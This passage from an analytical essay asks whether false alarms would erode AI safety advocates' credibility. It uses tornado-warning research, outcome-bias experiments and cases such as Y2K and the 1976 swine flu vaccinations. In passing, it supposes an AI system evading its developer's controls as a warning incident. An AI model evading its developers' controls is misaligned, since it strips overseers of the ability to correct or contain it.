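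The studies also measured different kinds of response. People asked about an imaginary tornado may give the answer that sounds sensible. Trainor and colleagues instead asked what people had done in a recent storm, though their telephone survey included only survivors who agreed to talk.

Deaths can also reveal a change in behaviour too small for a survey to detect. Suppose people who don't shelter are ten times as likely to die as those who do. If the share who shelter falls from 80% to 75%, expected deaths rise by about 16%, which is within the range Simmons and Sutter found. A survey of 800 people, half of them from places with many false alarms, could easily miss that five-point difference. But Lim and colleagues' four surveys, if pooled, should have been large enough to detect it, provided the counties' false-alarm ratios varied enough. Their result is therefore evidence against a large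 effect, at least in that region.

Repeated false alarms probably weaken the response to later warnings somewhat but rarely destroy it. Many Americans still take shelter during tornado warnings, even though three-quarters of those warnings are false. The fable, in which everyone stops coming after a few false alarms, poorly describes how most people treat weather warnings.

### Why the effect could be stronger for AI

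Sheltering from a tornado usually takes a few minutes, and the people who do it are protecting themselves. When a precaution is this easy, people can lose much of their faith in a warning and still have reason to obey it. Suppose someone would shelter at a 1% chance of a tornado. If past false alarms lead them to cut their estimate from 24% to 18%, they will still shelter. But suppose a minister would accept an expensive compute control only at a 10% chance of disaster. If the minister cuts their estimate by the same proportion, from 12% to 9%, they will no longer support the control.

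People may also hear much more about AI's false alarms than about false tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was false, or why. That may help explain why people think false alarms are so rare. Companies that lost sales to a needless compute control would have good reason to remind legislators of it, as Nvidia did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Legislators might then overestimate the number of false alarms.

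Advocates also start with less trust than a weather service. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, about 41% described a reasonable prediction that didn't come true. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. Some people are this suspicious of the Weather Service even though it has no quarrel with them. Advocates who ask for a law that some listeners already oppose will probably face more suspicion.

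About a quarter of tornado warnings come true, and those that do remind people why they should listen. In the road-salting game, between 32% and 47% of the computer's warnings were correct. Warnings about losing control of AI may not come true until the disaster itself. Lesser incidents, such as an AI system evading its developer's controls, could also remind people to listen, but only if they see the incidents as signs of the same danger.

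Explaining a false alarm seems to limit the damage. A false alarm usually doesn't reduce people's response to later warnings if they understand why it happened, according to *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre. A meteorologist can often show that a storm weakened or changed course, but an AI safety advocate may be unable to explain as clearly why a decade passed without a disaster, unless the controls left records such as reports of failed safety tests.

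Early mistakes may be especially hard to repair. In a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, summarised by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, people who began with a very inaccurate forecaster still distrusted it after its accuracy improved. Many legislators are hearing from AI safety advocates for the first time, so a costly false alarm now might do more lasting harm to the advocates' credibility than it would to that of a group with a long and mostly good record.

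### Why the effect could be weaker for AI

The experiments and the tornado studies all examine repeated false alarms. Mackie warns that people respond differently to a single one. The British participants whose forecaster exaggerated had false alarms in about half of their first nine seasons, yet their bids fell by only about 8%. If a government adopts one major compute control that turns out to be needless, audiences may forgive it as a single mistake.

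The effect depends largely on how people count false alarms. An advocate may see ten years of campaigning as one warning that the danger could arrive at some point, while a critic may count a separate false alarm for every new model that caused no catastrophe and every forecast date that passed. Advocates who keep naming new dates make the critic's count easier to defend.

The public may also forget false alarms over time. If people can't say how often tornado warnings fail in their own county, most are unlikely to keep track of AI warnings over decades. But the companies that paid for the controls will remember, and so will some of the officials who imposed them. Advocates could therefore lose little credibility with the general public but much more with the people they most need to persuade.

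Officials have staff who can examine the reasons for a warning, so they might rely less on the record of whoever issued it. But professionals also grow tired of false alarms. In 2012, security officers at the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee ignored an alarm set off by three intruders because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. Ministers don't receive hundreds of warnings about AI catastrophe, but they receive many warnings about other things, which could make them less patient with those about AI.

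Advocates can also state their odds, which helped people in the road-salting game. The benefit might be smaller for AI. Participants in the game learned every night whether the roads had frozen, so they could gradually see that the odds were sound, but nobody can check a 5% chance of losing control of AI that way.

A false alarm about something terrible may leave people frightened instead of indifferent. In January 2018, people in Hawaii received a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Many of them felt fear and anxiety for days after officials had said there was no threat, according to UC Irvine (2019). We can't tell from this how they would respond to a second alert, and a missile due within minutes is much easier to fear than an AI system that may be built in ten years.

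Terrorism alerts resemble AI warnings more closely than tornado warnings do, because the threat is rarer and governments' motives are more open to dispute. *Underestimating terrorism threat* (de Vries, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz) draws on existing research to explain how such alerts could lead the public to underestimate the risk of an attack. The paper is theoretical, so it gives a reason to worry about AI warnings but does not estimate the size of the effect.

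Past warnings about technology are an even closer comparison. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He chose old cases because later knowledge could show which fears had been justified. But his aim was to find clues that would help readers judge whether a new warning was sound, not to measure how much less an audience listens after a false one.

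Another difference is that millions of people decide for themselves how to respond to a tornado warning, while a legislature makes one decision for everybody. A small loss of trust in tornado warnings leads a small share of people to stay where they are. In a legislature, an 8% fall in willingness to act may change nothing if support for a compute control is strong, but it could defeat the bill if the vote is close.

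Each participant in the experiments also heard from only one forecaster. Americans also get most tornado warnings from a single national service, but warnings about AI come from many separate groups. These studies therefore can't test whether one group's mistake would discredit the others, as in Tirole's model of collective reputation.

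## Do people judge a warning by its outcome, its stated odds or the policy it asks for?

The insurance argument protects AI safety advocates only if their audience accepts it. An advocate who asked for a compute control because of a 10% chance of catastrophe can fairly ask people to judge whether that estimate was reasonable. Legislators may instead judge the advocate by the decade that then passed without a catastrophe, or by the control itself and the burden it placed on them.

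### What a fair audience would conclude

Even a fair audience should lose some trust in an advocate when the catastrophe they warned of doesn't happen. Suppose an advocate puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. A minister who can't tell whose estimate is better gives each a 50% chance of being right. The advocate's estimate implies a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe, and the sceptic's implies 99%. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 0.91. After such a decade, the minister should multiply the odds in the advocate's favour by this ratio, which is the small shift already noted in reply to Mueller. The minister's trust, meaning the probability that the advocate's estimate was the right one, then falls from 50% to about 48%.

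If the minister starts with trust *T*, the advocate says *a* and the sceptic says *b*, trust after a quiet decade is

*T*(1 − *a*) / [*T*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *T*)(1 − *b*)].

The table applies the same reasoning to other cases. The minister always starts at 50%, and the sceptic always says 1%.

| What the advocate said | What happened | Likelihood ratio | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No catastrophe | 0.91 | 48% |
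| 90% | No catastrophe | 0.10 | 9% |
| 10%, in ten independent warnings | No catastrophe after any of them | 0.39 | 28% |
| 10% | No catastrophe, under a control that halved the risk | 0.95 | 49% |
| 90% | No catastrophe, under a control that halved the risk | 0.55 | 36% |
| 10% | Catastrophe, with survivors | 10 | 91% |

An advocate who gave odds of 10% loses about a twentieth of the minister's trust. In the earlier invented example, a control was no longer worth pushing for once advocates stood to lose 13% of their credibility if it proved needless. Against this sceptic, an advocate could state odds of up to about 24% before losing that much credibility with a fair audience.

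When no catastrophe follows, ten warnings reduce trust far more than one only if they are independent. If ten advocates each give a 10% chance of catastrophe in the same decade, they have made one forecast between them. A decade without a catastrophe should lower trust in that forecast to 48%, compared with 28% if the ten warnings were independent.

A control that reduced the risk makes the quiet decade less informative, and this helps confident advocates most. If the control had halved the danger, an advocate who put the risk at 90% would keep 36% of the minister's trust instead of 9%. The most confident advocates therefore have the strongest motive to claim that the control worked. A minister should give that claim more weight if the advocate said beforehand how much the control would help.

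### What people do once they know the outcome

Real audiences react more strongly than this, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated his physician's decision to operate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. The researchers asked eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

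Twenty students are too few to show how large the effect is. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. People rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The difference was bigger than in the original study, where students who read both versions could remember their first answer and repeat it. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations, though that estimate is rough.

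A patient's death is a much worse outcome than a needless compute control. Baron and Hershey came closer to the advocates' situation when they showed 40 students a set of gambles. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He took the $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across four such pairs, missing a gain lowered the rating of the safer choice by about five points, while losing a gamble lowered the rating of the riskier choice by about ten.

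The students therefore judged a risk that went wrong more harshly than caution that proved needless. They gave positive ratings to all four of the safer choices that missed a gain, and negative ratings to three of the four gambles that lost. This is good news for advocates, but the man in the story knew exactly how much he had missed. Nobody would know what AI developers might have built without a compute control, so companies and advocates could each offer their own estimate.

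Students rated a needless medical test even more favorably. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of having a cancer, which she and her physician had agreed to treat immediately only if the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. The test had costs and dangers, and it could not change the treatment because even a positive result would have raised her chance of cancer to only about 17%. When the woman turned out to be healthy, students rated the decision to test her 16.8 and the correct decision, not to test her, −1.0, perhaps because looking for a danger seems responsible whatever one finds. People might favor a reporting duty for the same reason. But the students did not have to pay for the test, and nobody in the story objected to it.

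Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the question of credibility, because it tested whether people would rely on the same person again. In it, 111 students in a class on decision-making each imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The students then read that the classmate had chosen twice and had either won or lost both times. Of the 55 who read about two losses, 20 became less willing to let the classmate choose again, compared with one of the 56 who read about two wins. In some versions, the classmate who lost had chosen more sensibly, by leaving a deck of unknown composition after it produced a black card. Still, 30 of the 55 who read about losses did not change their minds.

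These experiments gave people the odds, which left little room for hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was more predictable than it was. Outside the laboratory, the two biases can work together. After a quiet decade, a minister may feel that the sceptic had obviously been right all along. Suppose the minister initially had 50% trust in the advocate but now remembers it as 30%. A fair update for the quiet decade then lowers it to 28%. Ten independent warnings, each followed by a quiet decade, would reduce trust by the same amount in a fair audience that had followed them from the start.

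### When the outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey don't claim that people should always ignore outcomes. An outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, and it may be the best evidence available if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead. Suppose an employee of an AI company calls for a control and hints at alarming test results that the company won't release. If a decade then passes without serious harm, the public, unable to examine the results, has fair reason to doubt that they were as alarming as the employee implied. When an advocate publishes all the evidence, people can judge the warning by that evidence, which is a better basis than the outcome.

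People can also learn about the odds from a series of similar decisions. Someone who draws repeatedly from an unknown deck learns how many red cards it holds, but would learn little from a single draw. For the same reason, an advocate's repeated forecasts of AI abilities are a better test of their judgment than one forecast of catastrophe.

Four years later, the same two researchers examined the case for judging by outcomes in *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992). According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron criticised research on the habit for failing to show that it was a bias. Lipshitz accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning backwards from an effect to one of its possible causes. With AI warnings, the fallacy would be to conclude that a forecaster who raised a false alarm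 was careless, because careless forecasters raise false alarms.

A false alarm is some evidence that the forecaster was careless if careless forecasters raise more false alarms. Given the likelihood ratios above, this inference is very weak after a 10% forecast and much closer to sound after a 90% one.

### How much a stated number protects the forecaster

People made better decisions in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game when they were shown the odds. Whether giving odds also protects the forecaster's credibility seems to depend on how high the odds were and whether the event happened.

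In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read about an erupting volcano. Depending on the version, a volcanologist said that the lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or both. The lava then went further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, least after giving only the number and most after saying only "unlikely". Adding "20% likelihood" in brackets after "unlikely" did little to reduce the loss.

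This is the reverse of a needless compute control, because the unlikely disaster happened. It is a better guide to how people would judge a sceptic who had called an AI catastrophe unlikely just before one occurred. The same three researchers had also examined the opposite mistake, a "likely" event that didn't happen, in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*. Stating the odds as a number protected a forecaster's credibility only when the odds were low. If no catastrophe happens, an advocate who said it was 90% likely can therefore expect to lose at least as much credibility as one who called it "likely".

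Advocates who give low odds of a disaster are in a different position if a decade passes without one, because the outcome they called more likely has occurred. Two online experiments with 859 people in total covered this case. Participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser told some of them that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). The adviser told others that a substantial rise was "likely" or had about a 70% or 75% chance. All participants then imagined following the forecast and learned what the stock did.

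When a stock with low odds of rising did rise, people thought better of an adviser who had given the odds as a number than of one who had said "unlikely", and the reverse was true when it didn't rise. The wording made no difference when the odds were high. The difference at low odds is probably because "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to it happening. Jenkins (2018) proposed that audiences judge a communicator by whether the phrase drew attention to what actually happened.

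"A 10% chance of catastrophe" draws attention to the catastrophe, even though it also means a 90% chance of a decade without one. If none occurs, an advocate who used that phrase may get little credit, while someone who said "catastrophe is unlikely, but we should prepare for it" may get more. The second phrase is also easier to ignore, and the speaker would lose more credibility if the catastrophe came. Stating a low number therefore makes the speaker's credibility depend less on the outcome.

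Advocates who can't honestly give a single number may be able to give a range without losing more credibility. Jenkins and colleagues compared "20%" with "15–25%" and "10–30%" in forecasts of floods and forest fires, and found no significant difference in how much credibility the forecaster lost. Charlotte Dries, who studied how scientists communicated during the pandemic, likewise concluded in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) that explaining uncertainty "does not appear to harm trust". She thought scientists who overclaimed had irritated people when the evidence changed, and might have lost some trust. But estimates of AI risk differ so much that a range covering them all might look like ignorance.

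### Advice without the odds

Advocates often tell legislators to pass a bill without giving a probability. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how well people follow such bare advice. In each of 100 rounds, students either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The probability of the loss, *P*, changed every round and averaged 50%. By the rule that Roulston and Smith applied to the fable, a cost of 75 tokens was worth paying only when *P* was above 75%. Without a forecast, a player would do best to take the risk every time, so a forecast was useful only when it told the player to pay instead. Bolton and Katok call such a forecast a siren. Some students saw *P* each round, others saw only advice to pay or to take the risk, and others saw both. The advice followed the same rule, and the instructions told students that following it would earn them the most money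 on average.

| What students saw, with a cost of 75 tokens | Took the risk when that was best | Paid when that was best |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 77% | 22% |
| Advice only | 86% | 62% |
| Probability only | 81% | 88% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Advice without a probability worked well when it told students to carry on as usual, but much less well when it told them to pay. Adding the probability raised the share who paid from 62% to 82%. Asking a government to restrict AI training that it would otherwise allow is like telling the students to pay.

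Part of the reason was a cry-wolf effect. The more often earlier forecasts had pointed the wrong way, the less likely students were to obey a siren. Bolton and Katok estimate that each such forecast lowered the odds of obeying by about 5% for students who could see the probability and about 9% for those who saw only advice. But students also learned to obey sirens more often as they played, so the misleading forecasts slowed this learning more than they destroyed trust.

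Bolton and Katok then tested whether explaining the advice could replace stating the probability. They told some of a second group of 118 students exactly how the advice weighed the cost against the probability of a loss. The explanation did little for students who couldn't see the probability. Assuring legislators that experts have weighed the risks will probably do little too, unless the advocate also gives the odds.

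Forecasters have it easier in the game than in politics, because the game's probabilities were correct and students saw after every round whether the loss had occurred. The results still suggest that stating the odds of a rare disaster makes people more likely to act on an advocate's warning and less likely to hold a false alarm against the advocate.

### The warnings people hear most

Stating the odds helps only if the odds reach the audience. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other forecasters did. The public was therefore more likely to see the confident forecasts, which often came from people with less expertise.

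In *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 such forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. They found that all 48 whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 were wrong. Fischbeck complained that many of the forecasters had never admitted to any uncertainty about the date.

If each of the 48 forecasts had an independent 10% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would fail was about 0.6%. A fair audience that started out thinking the 10% figure and a sceptic's figure of 1% were equally likely to be right would, after seeing all 48 fail, give the 10% figure only about a 1% chance of being right. But forecasts about the same climate over the same years are not independent, so their failures are weaker evidence than 48 separate failures would be.

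Labroots (2021) reported Rode's warning that a string of failed apocalyptic forecasts "can undermine the public's trust in the underlying science". The failed forecasts make that plausible but can't show that it has happened. They also don't weaken the evidence that the climate is warming, which never depended on predictions of an apocalypse by a particular date.

AI safety advocates could face the same problem even if most of them are careful. Suppose nine advocates say 10% and one says 90%, and the confident one gets nearly all the attention. A minister who wrongly remembers the whole field as having said 90% will cut trust in it to 9% after a quiet decade, which would be the correct calculation if the memory were accurate. The nine can reduce the damage by publicly disputing the 90% while their disagreement is still news, rather than after the forecast has failed.

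### When the warning comes with a request

Advocates may find it hard to protect a forecast by keeping it separate from their request for a control. In the stock experiments, the adviser never told anyone whether to buy, but people read a recommendation into the forecast anyway. The best predictor of the adviser's credibility was whether a clear implied recommendation had turned out to be good advice. Once the researchers accounted for this, the forecast's numerical error made no further difference. If legislators respond the same way, they will remember an advocate who said "10%" mainly as someone who wanted a control, and ask whether they are glad to have had it.

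Advocates could also lose trust by asking for a policy, before there is any outcome. Jenkins and colleagues measured credibility by asking how knowledgeable an expert seemed and how far people trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information. A request for a control may immediately raise doubts about the advocate's bias, while a decade without the predicted harm mainly raises doubts about their knowledge.

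Suppose a campaigner puts the risk at 10%, and a minister thinks the campaigner is equally likely to believe that figure or to believe 2% and be exaggerating to win votes. The minister's own estimate would then be 6%, the average of the two. A minister who would accept the compute control only if the risk were at least 10% will refuse it, even though nobody has yet raised a false alarm.

A decade without a disaster will do almost nothing to settle the minister's suspicion that the campaigner exaggerated the danger. Such a decade had a 90% chance if the campaigner's stated odds were right and a 98% chance if the danger was really 2%, so the minister's belief in the campaigner's honesty should fall only from 50% to about 48%. The campaigner needs another way to show good faith, such as opposing controls that the stated odds don't justify. This would be consistent with Carlsmith's criticism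 of advocates who want restraint even at very low risk. An advocate who supports every proposed restriction will find it harder to persuade anyone that they based their policy on their estimate of the risk.

Stating the odds alongside the request also lets listeners weigh the probability against what they stand to lose, which they can't do from advice alone. Bolton and Katok's students who could see the probability tended to take the risk only at lower odds of loss than the rule allowed, apparently because they were more cautious than the rule was designed for. A minister can make a similar adjustment in either direction. One who cares more about economic growth than the advocate does can accept the 10% estimate, refuse the control, and still trust the advocate's next estimate. If the advocate says only "pass this bill", a minister who rejects the bill has to reject the advocate's judgement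 too.

Students who saw both the advice and the probability did almost as well as those who saw the probability alone, and were no more prone to the cry-wolf effect. So adding a request to an honest forecast need not make it less useful, at least when listeners have no quarrel with the forecaster. But Bolton and Katok's advice was designed to serve the students' own interests, and the students knew this. No forecaster in these experiments asked for a law that would cost some listeners money or offend their politics, so campaigning for a compute control could reduce trust considerably more.

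How people judge a warning probably also depends on what the advocate asks for. Someone who wants a ban on large training runs appears to predict that those runs would be disastrous, whatever odds they give, so ten years without a disaster will seem to contradict them. Someone who asked only for tests, which then found nothing, is in much the same position as the physician who ordered the needless X-ray, whom the students admired.

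## Earlier precautions that came to look needless

A few historical cases can show what happens to officials and scientists who ask for an expensive precaution and then have to explain why the danger never came. Experiments on false alarms can't show this. Five of the best-known cases are the Year 2000 computer repairs, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, France's flu purchases of 2009, the biologists' pause on genetic engineering in the 1970s, and American controls on computing in the 1990s. These five aren't a representative sample, because a list of cases people still talk about is unlikely to include a precaution that lapsed without embarrassing anyone.

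### Telling a needless precaution from one that worked

In the preparedness paradox, a precaution that worked looks needless. One can check whether it was needed by finding a place that faced the same danger without the precaution.

Suppose an official thinks a computer fault is equally likely to be serious or trivial. A country that has repaired its computers has a 90% chance of avoiding trouble if the fault is serious and a 99% chance if it is trivial. If that country avoids trouble, the official should lower the probability that the fault was serious only slightly, from 50% to 48%. A country that made no repairs might have only a 10% chance of avoiding trouble if the fault is serious and a 95% chance if it is trivial. If that country avoids trouble, the official should lower the probability from 50% to about 10%.

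The second calculation assumes that the unprepared country really was unprepared, and much of the argument over the Year 2000 repairs is about this assumption. If last-minute work gave the country an even chance of escaping a serious fault, the probability falls only to 34%.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Early programmers saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, consultants and government officials were warning that the error could affect lifts, aircraft and power stations as well as payrolls and accounts. President Clinton created a council to coordinate repairs in February 1998, and Britain and Australia ran similar programmes.

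The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the Year 2000 problem at about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner estimated it at $150–225 billion. The worldwide figure of $500 billion came from a Newsweek journalist, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

The Y2K bug caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) says that the worst failure reported in Australia or New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. He argues that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted, and his main evidence is what happened in countries that spent little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated late that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay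 away from Italy and Germany for five weeks. Both countries had no serious trouble, nor did small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare.

The Senate committee found it "somewhat surprising" that so few Y2K problems had been reported abroad, and offered several explanations. Foreign governments may have done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised, using tools and experience the Americans had already paid for. Multinational companies had fixed their own systems in the countries where they operated. Some operators switched to manual control for the night. Failures may also have gone unreported. The official international website listed no incidents for 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, although reliable news services had reported some there. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed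 to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

Quiggin has good replies to some of this. If the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that each needed checking, Italy could not have made itself safe in a few weeks by borrowing fixes developed elsewhere. If borrowing did work that quickly, Australia should have waited and done the same. Having fewer computers doesn't explain Italy's safety either, because the standard account implied that countries relying on old machines and old code would suffer most.

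But Quiggin's comparison rests mainly on one country, which he describes in prose without tabulating spending and failures. He also says the panic was confined to English-speaking countries, while the committee noted that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. And Italy did repair its critical systems, though advocates of the repairs thought the work inadequate. The comparison is therefore fairly strong evidence against checking every fax machine, but much weaker evidence against repairing a bank's mainframe. Quiggin himself wanted vigorous repairs to systems that could not be allowed to fail, and would have fixed the rest when they broke.

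Neither Quiggin nor the committee was neutral. Quiggin had published sceptical articles in 1999, and before the committee declared the spending justified, it had held 35 hearings to push companies and agencies to act.

They also disagree about when the evidence changed. The committee defended the repairs by citing what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 found a rate of 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower. Quiggin thinks the evidence was already clear by the middle of that year. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, and many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, yet nobody had reported a critical system failing. On the insurance argument, it could have been right to start the repairs but wrong to carry on with all of them.

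Hardly anyone was blamed for the mistake, if it was one. In its report, the committee thanked the leading advocates by name, including John Koskinen, the head of Clinton's council, who later ran the Internal Revenue Service. Quiggin attributes the lack of blame to incentives inside organisations. A manager who skipped the repairs risked a lawsuit if anything failed, while one who overspent could always say that the spending had worked. Afterwards, nobody who had approved the money had a reason to ask whether it was wasted. Australia's official account of a programme estimated at A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

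Many of the spenders also benefited from the work, because they had replaced old computers or made the first full list of what they owned. By 6 January, Rankin (2000), a New Zealand columnist, was arguing in *Rankin On Thursday* that the benefits had exceeded the costs, although he noted that some people already called the scare a conspiracy by consultants.

Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that the sceptics had received "vindication, but no credit" and that almost nobody had changed their mind. Programmers who replied to him still remembered real faults. One had worked on software for medical laboratories and said that patients could have been harmed if the laboratories' instruments had all failed at once.

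The Y2K warnings may have hurt the credibility of climate scientists, who had nothing to do with them. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), Quiggin recalls that climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K repairs beforehand. As soon as the date passed quietly, they began citing the episode as proof that experts exaggerate, and one Australian think tank did so within about two weeks. He doesn't show that this persuaded anyone, but opponents will evidently use one group of experts' apparent false alarm against experts in an unrelated field.

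### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught an influenza virus resembling the one blamed for the pandemic of 1918. Tests showed that it had infected more than 200 of them. David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended buying enough vaccine to offer it to everyone in the country, and President Ford agreed.

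In his memo, Sencer made the insurance argument that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Sencer and Millar (2006) give the program's budget as $137 million in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Newspapers reported $1.9 billion because Congress had put the money into a much larger spending bill, and the public continued to believe the larger figure.

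The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in people who had been vaccinated. Early estimates put their risk of the syndrome at about 1 in 105,000, eleven times the risk without vaccination, and their risk of death at 1 in 2 million. At those rates, 45 million vaccinations would mean roughly 430 cases, about 390 of them caused by the vaccine, and about 22 deaths. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. By then, only one case of swine flu that autumn, in Missouri, had not been directly traceable to pigs.

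The preparedness paradox hardly applies here. Most Americans and nearly everyone abroad had gone unvaccinated, yet the virus had not spread among them. Some states had vaccinated 80% of their adults and others no more than 10%, with the same result. The vaccine could not have stopped an epidemic in places that had scarcely used it, so people could see within a year that there had been no epidemic to prevent.

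The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer in February 1977. The news broke while the two men were attending a televised meeting about flu vaccine, and reporters took it for a public sacrifice. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, which Califano commissioned, gives more mixed reasons. Califano's staff felt that Sencer had run the agency for too long, after more than ten years, that swine flu had made him less effective, and that a change of administration was a convenient time to replace him. The failed precaution was therefore only one of three reasons, and perhaps not enough by itself. Sencer also continued to work in public health. In *Swine-Origin Influenza*, he says he was involved in the responses to both the 1976 virus and the 2009 pandemic.

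Neustadt and Fineberg thought the CDC had lost more than its director had. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they quote a television science reporter who said that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press regarded as above suspicion, and had now lost its innocence. They predicted that when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine, people would accuse it of crying wolf. They were astonished that nobody from Sencer upwards seemed to have considered this beforehand, although almost every expert had told him that a pandemic was less likely than not. He had planned for the worst case and neglected the most likely one, in which there would be side effects and lawsuits but no pandemic. The earlier rule for deciding whether to push for a control includes the credibility that would be lost if the control proved needless, and he had left that out.

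Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were also proud of having refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, which they thought would be unscientific. *Reflections* argues that this left President Ford with no grounds for changing course when the summer passed without another outbreak. He had announced the programme because a pandemic was possible, and his advisers kept telling him that it was still possible, with a probability unknown. A stated figure of, say, 10% in March could have fallen to 2% in August.

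Neustadt and Fineberg would have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject people, which Sencer had tied together. Making the vaccine was urgent because it grew in fertilised hens' eggs and the industry was about to slaughter the roosters. Injections could have waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. In March, one member of the government's vaccine committee had made a similar proposal, to stockpile the vaccine without giving it to people. This is close to the plan to build meters into chips and leave them switched off.

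Sencer and Millar answer that a second outbreak might have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. Leading sceptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have done the vaccinating in two months if swine flu had reappeared. Nobody can settle who was right, but waiting for the trigger would have spared the people the vaccine paralysed. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. They conceded, though, that the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate and that Ford's prominent part in it had been a mistake.

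Whether the next warning suffered is harder to establish than the book's prediction suggests. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that the affair set off an "enduring public backlash against flu vaccination", but testing that would require comparing vaccination rates over many years with what they would otherwise have been. The first test came in early 1977, when a different flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine against it had been mixed with the swine flu vaccine and was unavailable because the programme was suspended. Califano called a meeting open to the press, included experts from outside the influenza field, and released the mixed vaccine for people at high risk less than eight weeks after the suspension. The New York Times and the Washington Post both approved. A new official who made his reasons public could recover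 some trust quickly, at least for a modest request.

### France's flu purchases of 2009

When a new swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, enough to give two each to about three-quarters of the population. The pandemic was milder than governments had feared. One dose was enough for most people, and fewer than one in ten people got vaccinated. In January 2010 Bachelot cancelled 50 million doses. Opponents accused her of wasting public money and enriching drug companies, and comedians made the unused vaccine a running joke. Doctors were also angry, because she had set up vaccination centres in gymnasiums instead of relying on their surgeries.

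The pandemic killed about 300 people in France, so the danger was real but overestimated. The vaccine could not explain why the pandemic was mild, since most of the country never took it. As in 1976, a large unvaccinated population made the overreaction visible. One of the vaccines was later linked to narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, but the ridicule had already begun.

Bachelot had also kept a large stockpile of masks. Around 2010 France held about a billion surgical masks and some 700 million of the closer-fitting type that protects medical staff. By early 2020 it had little more than 100 million surgical masks for adults and almost none of the closer-fitting ones. Nurses and doctors went without during the first wave of Covid-19. Old recordings of Bachelot defending her precautions began to circulate, commentators apologised to her, and in July 2020 she returned to government as culture minister.

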